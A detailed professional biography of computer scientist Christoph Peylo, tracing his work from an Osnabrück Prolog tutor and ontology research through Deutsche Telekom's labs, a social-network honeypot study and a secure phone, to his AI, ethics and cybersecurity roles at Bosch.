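# Christoph Peylo: a professional biography

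## Doctorate in artificial intelligence and first software jobs, to 2006

Christoph Peylo is a German computer scientist and manager who has worked on artificial intelligence and computer security, first at a university and later in large companies. He joined Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, in 2006 and moved in 2017 to Robert Bosch GmbH, an engineering group that makes car parts, power tools and household appliances. The public record of his career consists of research papers, company statements, membership lists and speaker profiles. These profiles are short, usually undated biographies that speakers tend to supply themselves.

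Most of the evidence for the years before 2006 comes from the papers. A speaker profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), *Christoph Peylo*, covers the period in two sentences. He studied computer science, computational linguistics (the study of human language by computer) and AI, took a Ph.D. in AI, and then held jobs ranging from software engineer to managing director of a software company. The profile names no university or company, and the only year it gives is 2006, when he left for Telekom. It is also unclear whether he studied the three subjects in one degree course or several, and the date of his first degree is unknown.

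Researchers print their employer's address under their names, so the addresses and dates on Peylo's papers place him in Osnabrück around 2000 and in a small town north of it by 2003.

### The Prolog tutor

Peylo's earliest entries in the computer science bibliography dblp date from 1999. He was then working at the Institute for Semantic Information Processing of the University of Osnabrück, in north-west Germany. The institute took part in the Virtual Campus, a project in which the universities of Hannover, Osnabrück and Hildesheim developed online teaching. Osnabrück's contribution included the VC Prolog Tutor, a web-based tutor for the programming language Prolog. Peylo described the tutor in 1999 with colleagues Wilfried Teiken, Claus-Rainer Rollinger and Helmar Gust.

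Prolog is an odd language to learn, even for people who can already program. Most languages have the programmer write out the steps of a computation. In Prolog the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the system searches for a proof of whatever the user asks. Here is a definition of "ancestor" in two rules:

`ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).`

`ancestor(X, Y) :- ancestor(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).`

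The first rule makes every parent an ancestor. The second makes X an ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of some Z who is a parent of Y. Both rules are logically correct, but if the only recorded fact is that Anna is Ben's parent, and a student asks whether Ben is an ancestor of Anna, the program never stops. It tries the second rule, whose first condition is another question about Ben's descendants, which leads it back to the second rule. If the student rewrites that rule to look for a child of X first, the program stops. A student who gets this wrong may understand the logic but not know how Prolog searches, or may not understand recursion at all, and the two need different help.

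A teacher in the room can find out which it is, but a student at home in 1999 usually had nobody to ask, and web courses were not much use for this. In *Adaptive and Intelligent Technologies for Web-based Education* (1999), a review of the field, Peter Brusilovsky, then at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that most of the thousands of online courses were little more than networks of static pages. His review covered systems that tried to do better, including the VC Prolog Tutor.

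Brusilovsky's survey names the Osnabrück tutor as one of only five systems capable of "passive" sequencing. Sequencing means choosing what a student should see next. In active sequencing, which Brusilovsky found to be much more common, the program plans a path through the material towards a learning goal. In passive sequencing, also known as remediation, the program waits until the student fails at a problem or a question, then offers material that might fill the gap.

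This review is useful as an outside description of the project, though its writer was not far removed from it. It appeared in a special issue of the German journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* on intelligent systems and "teleteaching", which Rollinger and Peylo edited. Peylo also wrote two short pieces for the issue, a look back at a 1999 conference on AI in education and a service section on teleteaching. By the end of 1999 he was both building a tutor and helping to organise the small research field around it. In June 2000 he presented the tutor again at a workshop in Montreal, in the paper *A web-based intelligent educational system for Prolog* (Peylo, Thelen and colleagues, 2000). The workshop's entry in the conference proceedings is under his name alone.

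### Why the tutor needed an ontology

Marking an answer wrong is easier than choosing material to remedy the mistake. To choose it, the program has to connect the mistake to a piece of missing knowledge, and that piece to the pages that teach it. Text written for humans is not enough for this, so the program also needs a list of what there is to know about Prolog and how the items are related. Researchers on tutoring systems call this the domain model. They keep it separate from the student model, which is the program's running estimate of what a particular student has understood.

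In *An Ontology as Domain Model in a Web-Based Educational System for Prolog*, Peylo, Teiken and colleagues (2000) proposed using an ontology as the system's domain model. In computer science, an ontology is a formal catalogue of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them. The term comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. They presented the paper in May 2000 at the annual conference of the Florida Artificial Intelligence Research Society (FLAIRS) in Orlando.

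One way to build such a catalogue is to draw a tree of concepts by hand and argue about where each one belongs. The Osnabrück group used formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that derives the order from a table. The rows are objects, the columns are attributes, and a cross means that the object has the attribute. The paper's example concerns three notions from logic: rule, inference procedure and inductive conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that four simple attributes describe them:

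| | plays a part in reasoning | joins premises to a conclusion | can go wrong though every premise is true | consists of steps for a machine to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | × | × | | |
| Inference procedure | × | | | × |
| Inductive conclusion | × | × | × | |

("Rule" here means a deductive rule of the kind Prolog applies. An inductive conclusion goes from observed cases to a general claim, as from many white swans to "all swans are white", and so it can fail.)

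For any set of objects A, A′ is the set of attributes that all the objects in A share. For any set of attributes B, B′ is the set of objects that have all the attributes in B. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) for which A′ = B and B′ = A. This means that A contains exactly the objects that have every attribute in B, and B contains exactly the attributes that all the objects in A share.

"Rule" has the first two attributes, but "inductive conclusion" has them too, so "rule" alone does not make a concept. The two objects together with those two attributes do, and a human reader might name this concept "step from premises to a conclusion". "Inductive conclusion" alone, with its three attributes, is a second, narrower concept. "Inference procedure" forms a third on a separate branch. The top concept contains all three objects and the single attribute they share. The bottom concept, included for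 mathematical completeness, has no objects and all four attributes.

The same table also determines the order between concepts. One concept lies below another, (A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂), when A₁ is a subset of A₂ or, equivalently, when B₂ is a subset of B₁, so the lower concept has fewer objects and more attributes. To place a new notion in the hierarchy, the author only has to fill in its row, because its position follows from the table.

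This is useful for a tutoring program. If a student treats an inductive conclusion as though it were as safe as a rule, the third column of the table shows exactly how the two differ, which is what the program needs to explain. The table also exposes gaps in the author's work. The program cannot distinguish two notions with identical crosses, so the author must either find an attribute that separates them or admit that they are the same notion.

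The method can't choose the attributes, and a careless choice will produce a consistent but useless hierarchy. The hierarchy also orders concepts by generality, which is not the same as the order in which to teach them. A student needs to understand rules before recursion, for example, but recursion isn't a kind of rule. A tutor that plans lessons therefore needs to know which concepts presuppose which others, and that information must come from a source other than the crosses in the table.

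Prolog teaching at Osnabrück continued after Peylo left. *Automatisierte Programmbewertung in der deduktiven/logischen Programmierung am Beispiel der Prolog-Ausbildung* (Thelen, Gust and Ludwig, 2017) described automated marking of Prolog exercises and exams in the university's AI module. Two of the three authors had been Peylo's co-authors in 2000. The shared subject and people make some continuity likely, though the later system may not use any of the tutor's code.

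### The dissertation

The University of Osnabrück accepted Peylo's doctoral thesis, which was published as a book in 2002. Its title, *Wissen und Wissensvermittlung im Kontext von internetbasierten intelligenten Lehr- und Lernumgebungen*, translates as "Knowledge and the teaching of knowledge in the context of internet-based intelligent teaching and learning environments" (Peylo, 2002). The 233-page book is number 257 in a German series of doctoral theses in AI, which dblp lists as *Dissertations in Artificial Intelligence*. Its inclusion in the series supports the later profile's description of his doctorate as one in AI.

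The catalogue entries for the book have no abstract, so its argument has to be inferred from related work. The best evidence is an article that Peylo published alone in *Künstliche Intelligenz* the following year, "Ontologiebasierte Wissensvermittlung für intelligente Lehr- und Lernumgebungen" (ontology-based teaching of knowledge for intelligent teaching and learning environments). Its title is nearly the thesis title with "ontology-based" added. In the thesis, Peylo most likely took the Orlando paper's idea of using an explicit, formal model of the subject as the core of the tutor and applied it to learning environments in general. Titles are weak evidence, though, and they don't reveal what the thesis concluded or whether Peylo tested the idea on students.

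The book appeared in 2002, and Peylo could have passed his oral examination that year or earlier. German universities usually require a thesis to be published before the doctorate is complete, and the examination may take place well before publication.

### The review with Brusilovsky

In 2003 Peylo and Brusilovsky, who had by then moved to the University of Pittsburgh, published a review, "Adaptive and Intelligent Web-based Educational Systems", in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. The review began by distinguishing two terms that people in the field tended to conflate. An adaptive system behaves differently for different students, based on a record of what each one knows or prefers. An intelligent system uses AI techniques to do things that a teacher would otherwise have to do, such as finding the error in a student's solution.

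Many systems are both intelligent and adaptive, but a system can easily be one without the other. A program that gives a beginner and an expert the same sophisticated diagnosis of a faulty proof is intelligent but not adaptive. AHA, a system from the 1999 survey, was adaptive but used hardly any AI. It assembled its pages separately for each reader by showing or hiding pieces of text according to conditions, a method Brusilovsky had described as flexible but low-level.

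The review then sorted the existing technologies into five groups. Two, intelligent tutoring and adaptive hypermedia, had long histories. Intelligent tutoring covers sequencing, the analysis of students' solutions, and help during problem solving. Adaptive hypermedia changes the content or links on a page to suit the reader, for instance by marking which links a student is ready to follow. The third group, adaptive information filtering, selects the few documents that matter to a given student from a large pool, much as a search engine or a recommendation service does.

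The other two groups, intelligent class monitoring and intelligent support for collaboration, use the records that a web server holds on many students at once. Class monitoring compares these records to find students who are falling behind, so that a teacher who never sees the class knows whom to write to. Collaboration support uses them to form working groups or to find a fellow student who can help with a particular problem. Both groups grew out of the matching of student models, the only technology Brusilovsky could identify in 1999 as coming from the web itself.

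It is impossible to tell from a joint paper how much of this is Peylo's own thinking. The classification clearly extends the one that Brusilovsky had published alone four years earlier. Peylo brought experience with a working tutoring system and had been active in the same workshops and special issues since 1999.

### Software Logistik im Artland

In the review, Brusilovsky and Peylo gave Peylo's affiliation as Software Logistik im Artland, Friedrichstr. 30, Quakenbrück. Quakenbrück is a small town north of Osnabrück, in a farming district called the Artland, and the firm had no obvious connection to education. TÜV Informationstechnik (2015) listed the same street address for SLA Software Logistik Artland GmbH in a security certificate for a product named Meat Integrity Solution. This is almost certainly the same company. According to a trade press report, *IT service provider SLA with new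 management* (2010), SLA dates from 1995 and sells business software to the food industry, above all to egg processors and meat companies.

An affiliation of this kind is good evidence that the author had a connection with the employer around the time of publication. It doesn't give a job title or start and end dates, and it can be out of date, since an author may change jobs in the months before a paper appears. The address on the Orlando paper puts Peylo at the Osnabrück institute in 2000. The 2002 thesis doesn't show that he still worked there, because a thesis names the university that grants the degree, which need not be the candidate's employer. He may therefore have gone to Quakenbrück at any time between 2000 and 2003, or worked in both places for a while.

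The software company that Peylo managed may have been SLA, but no source names him as a managing director there. SLA is the only software company to which a paper links him before 2006, and IAPP's profile dates his time as managing director to exactly those years. According to the trade report, Heinrich Quint, one of the founders, handed over operational management only in April 2010. Peylo could still have served alongside him, since a German limited company can have several managing directors at once, and Quint's successor took the title of spokesman for the management, which suggests shared leadership. But the profile's wording also allows for another firm, before or after SLA.

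His publications don't show what he did in the following years either. After the two articles of 2003, dblp lists nothing by him until 2008, two years after he joined Deutsche Telekom.

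## Deutsche Telekom, 2006 to 2017: research papers and a secure phone

Peylo joined Deutsche Telekom in 2006 at Deutsche Telekom Laboratories (T-Labs), its research and innovation unit in Berlin. The company and the Technical University of Berlin had started the unit in 2004, according to T-Labs (2025). It later became Telekom Innovation Laboratories. By about 2013 it had around 360 people at sites in Germany, Israel and California, and Deutsche Telekom expected it to work on medium-term projects that could become products.

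The best source for Peylo's rank is his author biography at the end of a 2017 journal article, *Creation and Management of Social Network Honeypots for Detecting Targeted Cyber Attacks* (Paradise, Shabtai and colleagues). According to the biography, he joined T-Labs in 2006 "as a Vice President" and worked there on AI, cyber security, the Internet of Things and "Industrie 4.0", a German term for networked factories. Because that term only came into use in 2011, the description must cover his whole time at the unit, and "Vice President" could be the rank he had reached by the end of it.

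IAPP's speaker profile also lists a post at T-Systems, the Telekom division that runs computer systems for companies and public bodies, but gives no title or years. His 2008 and 2014 papers both list the T-Labs address. He may have worked at T-Systems between or after those dates, or for both units at once, as his colleague Mehran Roshandel did in 2017.

Peylo probably moved from Telekom to Bosch while the 2017 article was under review, between its submission in March 2016 and its acceptance in June 2017. The printed version gives his address as Bosch and his e-mail as Telekom.

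### Requirements as scripts

Peylo's first publication from T-Labs was *On Restaurants and Requirements*, a 2008 workshop paper on why software projects go wrong. The paper starts from the common assumption that two thirds of errors come from forgotten or misunderstood requirements. Peylo blamed this partly on suppliers having to work out what the customer wants before there is a contract, when nobody is paying them to do it thoroughly. The usual shortcut is a use case, a diagram of the steps between a user and the system. Peylo thought such diagrams looked more precise than they were, because readers have to supply the meaning of each step.

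He proposed using scripts instead. A script, an idea from the AI researcher Roger Schank, is a structured description of a stereotyped sequence of events. The classic example is a visit to a restaurant, which has entry conditions (the restaurant is open and the customer is hungry), roles such as waiter and cook, a series of scenes, and results (the customer is no longer hungry and has less money). A computer can check such a description, for instance by testing whether the result of one script meets the entry conditions of the next.

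Peylo's own example came from a T-Labs project on automated building maintenance. When a device fails, the system calls a technician and activates the credentials that open the door to the room. If the technician doesn't arrive in time, the system calls again. Wrong credentials can set off an alarm. Once the device works again and the technician has left, the system deactivates the credentials.

He then wrote the scenario as a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace a name with a sequence of other names or of final outcomes. Three of the 25 rules describe a check on the device:

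`queryStateOfDevice ::= device, deviceWorks;`

`queryStateOfDevice ::= device, deviceFails, isAuthorized, queryStateOfDevice;`

`queryStateOfDevice ::= device, deviceFails, callTechnician, waitingForTechnician;`

If the device works, the check ends. If it fails while an authorised technician is in the room, a repair is under way, so the system checks again. If it fails and nobody is there, the system calls someone and waits.

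The grammar doesn't quite match the story. In the story, the credentials become active when the call goes out, but in the rules they become active only after the technician arrives. Following the replacements from the first rule also never leads to the rules for leaving the room, so the credentials stay active. These are small errors in an illustration, and they arguably help Peylo's case, since they are much easier to find in written rules than in a diagram.

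Peylo called the full collection of scripts for a project an "agreed ontology". The idea builds on his earlier work at Osnabrück, but unlike the concepts of Prolog, a customer's wishes change, so the people on a project would have to keep adding, removing and reordering scripts as their understanding grew. He also expected nearly every project to need its own ontology, even when another team had already worked in the same field. That is a lot of work for a method meant to help people who have no time or budget, and the paper presents a position and a sketch rather than a finished tool.

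### Thirteen publications

Between 2008 and 2017 dblp lists 13 items under Peylo's name:

| Subject | Items | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Software requirements | 1 | 2008 |
| Wireless networks | 6 | five in 2012, one in 2014 |
| Augmented reality | 5 | one in 2013, three in 2014, one in 2017 |
| Security | 1 | 2017 |

The table shows Peylo publishing on wireless research and later on augmented reality, the technique of laying digital images over a view of the real world. He worked with a separate group on each subject. Peter Dely, Andreas Kassler, Nico Bayer and Hans Joachim Einsiedler appear on all six wireless items, and Pan Hui, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, on all five about augmented reality. Peylo is listed last on ten of the twelve joint items. In computer science the last place often goes to the senior person who supervised the work or secured its funding. The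 convention is loose, but his place in the lists fits a vice president better than a full-time researcher.

The count of 13 is also a little high, because three of the wireless items describe one system, CloudMAC, which moves some of the work of a Wi-Fi access point into the cloud.

*Optimization of WLAN associations considering handover costs* (Dely, Kassler and colleagues, 2012) is a better sample of the wireless research. When a device switches between Wi-Fi access points, it has to log in again, which interrupts any download in progress. Always switching to the strongest signal can therefore cause needless interruptions. Someone walking quickly past three access points, for example, may leave the range of the second before the switch to it is complete, and would do better to skip it. The group used simulations to compare simple switching policies with an ideal one based on full knowledge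 of the future. The simple policies did reasonably well when little changed but badly when users moved a lot. A policy based on predictions of the near future did better, even when the predictions were inaccurate.

*When Augmented Reality Meets Big Data* (Huang, Hui and Peylo, 2014) was a more speculative piece on augmented reality. It argued that the technology had not moved beyond demonstrations because it lacked data about its surroundings, which phones, sensors and social networks could now supply. Augmented reality could in turn make large data sets easier to understand, for instance by outlining a library book through the shelves in front of it. The three considered the floating labels in travel apps of the time no better than a flat map.

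Peylo has one security paper in dblp from these eleven years, though his biography lists cyber security among his main fields. The database covers only publications, and companies have good reasons not to publish security work, since much of it would help attackers. A manager may also contribute by choosing and funding projects rather than writing papers. Work on products is even less likely to appear in journals.

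Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, credits Peylo with six US patents for Deutsche Telekom. One covers a platform for protecting small and medium-sized companies from cyber attack, and its other inventors include Asaf Shabtai and Yuval Elovici of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. Another covers a communication network made up of stopped vehicles. Patents often take years, and the patent office granted both in 2018, after he had left the company. They show that he worked with the Israeli group on more than the one paper, but they are little evidence that anyone built the inventions.

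The cooperation was much larger than Peylo's share of it. Elovici had led it for 14 years by 2017, and T-Labs had a site in Beer Sheva, where the university is located. TelecomTV's *I4.0* describes another product of the cooperation, a prototype that monitors industrial machines for sabotage. For a wind turbine, it checks whether the rotor is turning at the speed the predicted wind would produce. It is unclear whether Peylo worked on the prototype.

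### Fake employees as bait

A honeypot is a decoy, such as a server or an account, that nobody has an honest reason to contact, so anyone who does is worth investigating. In the 2017 article, Paradise and colleagues applied the idea to social networks by inventing employees of a real company and waiting to see who approached them.

They targeted the people behind "advanced persistent threats", which are patient attacks on one chosen organisation. Such attackers begin by studying the organisation's staff, often on professional networks, where its security systems can't detect them. The article describes a case in which someone posing as an IT manager from the Australian office of Trend Micro, a security firm, sent contact requests to several employees in its French offices, but the company directory listed no such person.

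Five of the seven authors worked at Ben-Gurion University. Roshandel and Peylo were from Telekom, which supported the research. The article doesn't specify each author's contribution, and Peylo's name again comes last. The method was at least two years old by then, since Telekom applied for a patent on it in April 2015, according to Trea's *Social network honeypot* (2016).

The trial ran for eight months at a large European company, which the authors do not name but say was not Deutsche Telekom. The team created seven fake employees, two women and five men, on LinkedIn and on Xing, a professional network used mainly in German-speaking countries. The company supplied names and places, and the team based the other details on what was typical in data it collected from real profiles. Each fake employee had the average age and more common gender for the job, and a career pieced together from those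 of people in similar posts. Only the first four had photographs.

A new profile without contacts looks suspicious, so the team built each profile's network in stages. They began with a few employees who knew about the trial, moved on to outsiders with more than 500 contacts, and only then approached employees who didn't know about it. For this last stage, their software picked people with many contacts, and above all many contacts in common with the fake profile. Five months in, an employee who had received a request couldn't find the sender in the company address book and asked the personnel department. The company then told the team to stop approaching its staff, so the team never used four of the seven profiles for that.

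Until then, about 70% of the unsuspecting employees had accepted, as had 91% of the popular outsiders on Xing and 77% on LinkedIn, and neither network had blocked a profile. Employees who did not know about the trial had also sent twenty requests themselves. The 70% is probably too high for the workforce as a whole, because the software had selected the people most likely to accept.

The article also reports that photographs raised acceptance, but this finding is less certain than it appears because the profiles without photographs were also the newest. The authors argue that the difference in the profiles' ages had no effect, but they also found that acceptance rose the longer a profile had existed. Their remark that women attract more contacts is based mostly on one successful female profile.

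In the trial, 28 incoming requests needed investigation, and eight of the senders remained suspicious. Two had empty profiles, and two had links to spam or scams. One contacted all seven fake employees on the same day, using a picture taken from a photo-editing website. The other three said they were looking for work and sent CVs. One of the CVs contained calls to the operating system that don't belong in a PDF, but nobody established who was behind it.

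The fake employees also had company e-mail accounts, which received 21 suspicious messages, all generic. One account received five of them before its owner had a profile anywhere, which suggests that someone was scanning the company for valid addresses.

To put a number on all this, the team borrowed a measure from the study of search engines, discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = r[1] + Σ r[i] / log₂ i, summed from i = 2 to n

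Here n is the number of requests investigated for a profile, and r[i] is 1 if the i-th was suspicious and 0 if it was harmless. Two harmless requests followed by a suspicious one give 1 / log₂ 3, or about 0.63. If the suspicious one came first, the score would be 1. The average across profiles with at least one investigated request was 1.336. This is hard to interpret because the score has no fixed maximum and the researchers themselves decided which requests were suspicious. The score also rises both when there are more suspicious requests and when they come earlier. It may help compare two fake profiles, but it can't show how many real attackers the method would miss.

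The authors say they could not confirm any planned attack, which they attribute to the short trial, the small number of profiles and the early stop. They also acknowledge that fake profiles may break the networks' terms of use and raise ethical problems, chiefly over the privacy of the people they contact. They respond that they had the company's approval, stored nothing about those people except that a request was accepted, and deleted the profiles afterwards. The trial does show convincingly that strangers can get into a company's social circle with little effort, but it does not establish whether the same method works against the strangers.

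### The secure phone

According to IAPP's profile, while at Telekom Peylo was also managing director of a Telekom start-up that developed a secure mobile phone "based on a bare metal hypervisor". The profile does not name the company or the phone.

Every phone has a kernel, the core of its operating system, which controls the memory and the hardware. Ordinary smartphones run on millions of lines of code, and one serious mistake in the kernel can give an attacker control of the whole device. A microkernel does only the jobs that must be done in the kernel, such as deciding which program may use which part of the memory. Everything else, including most of the software that operates the hardware, runs outside it with fewer privileges.

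A hypervisor is software that runs several operating systems on one device, each as if it were alone there. Some hypervisors run as a program inside an ordinary operating system, so whoever takes over that system controls everything on top of it. A bare metal hypervisor avoids this by running directly on the hardware. SYSGO, which sells such software, says the hypervisor divides the hardware into isolated virtual machines. A microkernel is a good base for this kind of hypervisor because it is small enough to check and is already designed to keep programs apart.

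On a phone, this allows one system for work and another for private use. On an ordinary phone, malicious code in a game can read the owner's work e-mail if it breaks into the kernel. On a divided phone, the same code can take over the entire private system but can't reach the work side unless it also exploits a flaw in the small layer underneath. The division doesn't protect work documents if the owner opens a malicious attachment on the work side.

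Telekom sold a phone of this type, the SiMKo 3, nicknamed the "Merkel phone" after the German chancellor. Deutsche Telekom's press release, which probably dates from 2013, describes a modified Samsung Galaxy S3 with a microkernel called L4 that had just 10,000 lines of code. Users swiped the screen to switch between the secure and the open system, and a separate crypto card encrypted the data. The phone cost €1,700 with a two-year contract. The Federal Office for Information Security had approved it for documents at the lowest of Germany's four levels of secrecy.

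According to the release, the L4 system came from the Technical University of Dresden, a Dresden start-up called Kernkonzept, T-Labs, and a Berlin start-up called Trust2Core. Telekom had spun off Trust2Core in 2012 to sell software that runs several operating systems on a microkernel. Trust2Core closely matches the company in Peylo's profile: it was a Telekom start-up in the city where he worked, it had the right technology, and it had contributed to a secure phone.

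Even so, no source names Peylo as Trust2Core's managing director. Stephan Maihoff was responsible for SiMKo at Telekom, and Implisense's *Trust2Core GmbH*, a company profile drawn from the commercial register, lists Navid Mohammadi and Riccardo Pascotto as the current directors. Pascotto is also on the T-Labs team. The company now only manages its own assets, so its present directors are weak evidence of who ran it when it was building phone software. The German commercial register keeps the names of former managing directors, so the older entries under HRB 149544 in Berlin should show whether Peylo was one of them.

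## Posts at Bosch since 2017: AI, cybersecurity and Digital Trust

Peylo has held at least three posts at Bosch. He first led the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI) and later a project called Digital Trust. By July 2024 he was Chief Cyber Security Officer, responsible for protecting the company against attack. Bosch's own statements cover the first post fairly well, but the evidence for the other two comes mostly from slides, event programmes and speaker profiles.

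### The AI centre

Bosch founded the centre because it expected AI to end up in nearly everything it sold. The company already made sensors, and Volkmar Denner, then its chief executive, wanted the devices containing them to learn from the measurements. In *Business year 2016* (2017), the press release that presented the centre, Denner predicted that within ten years hardly any Bosch product would be conceivable without AI. The company also expected products with AI to bring in 10% of its sales within five years, or about €7.3 billion at the 2016 level. Its examples included Mykie, a kitchen assistant that tracked what was in the fridge and wrote shopping lists.

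Denner's prediction also covered products that AI had helped to develop or manufacture, so even an ordinary drill would qualify if an AI system had checked it for faults at the factory. Bosch later brought the date forward to 2025 on the centre's website and extended the aim to all its products.

Bosch planned to invest €300 million in the centre by 2021, or €60 million a year over five years, just under 1% of its 2016 research and development spending. About 100 experts were to start work in Renningen near Stuttgart, Palo Alto in California and Bengaluru in India, and Bosch expected their number to grow several times over. An undated Bosch factsheet, *Research on artificial intelligence*, gives the founding date as 1 January 2017 and lists about 150 people at four sites, with Pittsburgh added and Sunnyvale in place of Palo Alto. By early 2020 Bosch had seven sites and was spending €100 million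 on an AI campus in Tübingen, with room for about 700 experts from the company, start-ups and public research institutes.

According to IAPP's profile, Peylo joined Bosch in 2017 "to establish" the centre. This probably means that he built it up, since Bosch had formed BCAI from existing competence centres, according to *Bosch*, a sponsor's text for the KONVENS 2022 conference. The press release of early 2017 doesn't mention Peylo, and the month of his arrival is unknown. An undated caption to a Bosch press photo gives his title as Global Head of BCAI. It lists only the three original sites, so it probably comes from his first year or so.

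Peylo was responsible for the centre as a whole, while Yasser Jadidi was its head of research. Jadidi, who had studied mathematics and written a thesis on control theory, led a research team of 60, according to Bosch's *Dr. Yasser Jadidi*. The centre also had to put its results to use, and Bosch promised that they would go directly into applications and products.

That promise came in an announcement about the University of Amsterdam, where Bosch was to fund ten doctoral students and postdocs working on deep learning with €3 million over four years. The centre's next university partnership was with Carnegie Mellon University. In June 2018, Bosch announced a research lab in Pittsburgh with Zico Kolter, who kept his post at the university. In the announcement (RoboticsTomorrow, 2018), Peylo called the university an important pillar of the centre's mission to develop "safe, robust and secure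 AI".

Kolter's research suited a manager with a background in both AI and security. An adversarial attack can make an image classifier fail to recognise a stop sign by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Testing the classifier against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail. Kolter was working on methods with provable resistance. A typical guarantee is that, for an input x and a limit ε, no change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε alters the classifier's answer. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as a big sticker across the sign.

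The Pittsburgh announcement is the last dated source that shows Peylo in charge of BCAI. By 31 October 2022 he had a different title, so he probably handed over during those four years. Michael Fausten, who had worked on vehicle safety and automated driving at Bosch, led the centre later. His profile from the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, *Michael Fausten*, doesn't give the dates he led it, and someone else may have led BCAI between the two men.

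### The code of ethics

Bosch presented a code of ethics for AI in February 2020, around the time of its annual conference on the Internet of Things. Bosch's *Code of Ethics for AI* lists five guidelines:

- AI products should reflect the company's motto, "Invented for life", which it explains as innovation combined with social responsibility.
- AI should not make decisions that affect people without a human arbiter.
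- AI products should be safe, robust and explainable.
- They should be trustworthy.
- Their developers should observe the law and follow ethical principles.

The second guideline is the most specific. Some of the others are so general that a company could claim to meet them with almost any product. A shorter Bosch text, *In brief*, adds a firmer limit as one of the company's "red lines": no AI may trade off the lives of individuals or groups. The usual example is an automated car that can't avoid a crash and whose software has to determine whom it hits.

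It is unclear whether Peylo contributed to the code. Bosch (2020) quoted Michael Bolle, its chief digital and technology officer, on making the Internet of Things safe and trustworthy, and no source names Peylo as a writer of the code. The third guideline resembles his 2018 remark about safe, robust and secure AI, but companies often reuse such phrases. BCAI also has the code on its website, and Peylo may still have headed BCAI in early 2020. It is plausible that someone consulted him, but there is no direct evidence.

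### Digital Trust

*Digital Trust as new Approach to AI Governance* (Peylo, 2022) gives Peylo's title as "SVP Prj. Digital Trust", meaning senior vice president for the Digital Trust project. The slides, dated 31 October, were for an event on cybersecurity in cars. The code "CDO/PJ-DT" at the foot of each page suggests that the project belonged to the chief digital officer's department.

Peylo started from the claim that trust in the Internet of Things was broken. He supported it by quoting four security experts, including Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, whose quotation was the word "hopeless". Three of the four quotations are single words from between 2010 and 2012, so they are weak evidence about products on sale in 2022.

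Peylo argued that trust needs either some form of legitimation or good experience over time, and that digital products change too much for experience to build up. A drill that has worked safely for ten years is still the same drill, while a connected thermostat may get new software overnight. The maker therefore has to establish trust deliberately, for each product and throughout its life. Laws and standards are a society's formal way of expressing what it expects.

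AI makes this harder because people may take a technical fault for bad intent. If a car's camera system often misses pedestrians with dark skin because its training pictures included too few of them, the people affected will see discrimination, whatever the engineers intended. Peylo pointed to several laws that were raising the standard, including the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and whose rules depend on the level of risk. He also listed German road traffic law, which by his summary requires accident prevention systems to take fundamental values into account. Bosch's red line on trading off lives concerns the same problem.

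The most concrete result he presented was a label to show buyers how far they could trust an AI product. Bosch, Siemens and other companies developed the specification for it with VDE, a German electrical engineering association. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) lists Peylo as one of the specification's two initiators.

VCIO stands for value, criterion, indicator and observable. Nobody can inspect a product for "privacy" as such, so the method breaks the word down into things that someone can actually check. For a doorbell camera, part of the breakdown might look like this:

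| Value | Criterion | Indicator | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The camera sends out no more video than it needs to | Hours of video that leave the house each day | A recording of its network traffic |
| Privacy | The owner can delete recordings | Time until a deleted clip is gone from the maker's servers | Server logs |

The overall rating combines the results, but Peylo's slides give no formula for this. If the camera does perfectly on the first criterion and fails the second, an average would give it a middling grade, and a buyer who cares about deletion wouldn't learn of the failure from that grade. Using the worst result as the grade avoids this, but then the maker can raise the grade only by improving that result.

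Peylo also wanted the label to help customers decide what degree of trust they needed, which requires a scale. He wanted it to show them, once the EU had accepted it, whether a product complied with the law, which is a yes-or-no question. One label can do both only if a particular grade marks the legal minimum.

The last slide recommends hybrid models, which combine what engineers already know with what a program learns from data. A braking system, for instance, could calculate its stopping distance from physics, d = v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the grip of the tyres. It would use a learned model only to estimate μ. An engineer can check the rest by hand and work out the effect of a bad estimate. If the real grip is half the estimate, the car needs twice the calculated distance to stop.

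### From a break-in to the cost of an attack

CyberCompare, a firm that advises companies on buying security services, published an interview with Peylo when he joined its advisory board. The interview is undated, but it gives his title as SVP Digital Trust, so it probably appeared closer to the 2022 slides than to the 2024 profiles.

In the interview, Peylo said that he got into security after someone broke into a system he was responsible for. He happened to be online and could watch what the intruder was doing. When the intruder started to upload a compiler, which could have been used to build tools suited to that machine, Peylo threw them out. His team then set up an entirely new system, a cautious choice because an intruder may leave a hidden way back in. The intruder had got in through a flaw that the team hadn't patched right away, and Peylo has taken updates "very, very seriously"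 ever since.

He told the story again in Evanta's *Governing Body Spotlight*, a profile for a network of security chiefs, and added that it had happened more than 20 years earlier. Even if he said this in 2026, the break-in happened no later than about the time he joined Telekom, and more likely while he was at the university or the software company. He named his work with Ben-Gurion University and the secure phone company as later milestones. Evanta's introduction calls him the phone company's founder, but he said only that he had been its managing director.

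CyberCompare also asked Peylo which half-truth about cybersecurity he heard most often. He said it was that cybersecurity is just a new word for IT security. IT security protects computers and networks, but Peylo argued that an attack can now reach things that are not connected to anything. He gave the example of an ordinary safe with a combination lock, which has no electronics to hack. Someone who has taken over a smart TV in the same room can still watch through its camera as the owner enters the combination.

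He argued against banning payments to attackers who use ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Professional attackers run their business like any other online platform, so each further attack costs them almost nothing. He thought the most successful defences made attacks harder to scale. If every device has its own password, for example, someone who cracks one has to start again with the next.

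An attacker's expected profit from one attempt is pR − c, where p is the chance that the victim pays, R is the ransom and c is the cost of the attempt. If one attempt in 10,000 brings in €200,000, the expected income is €20 per attempt. At a cost of €1, the attacker makes money even though almost every attempt fails. Better security makes the attacks unprofitable if it pushes the cost above €20. A ban on ransom payments lowers p instead. It would have to prevent more than 95% of payments to make attacks that cost €1 unprofitable, and Peylo considered bans difficult to enforce internationally.

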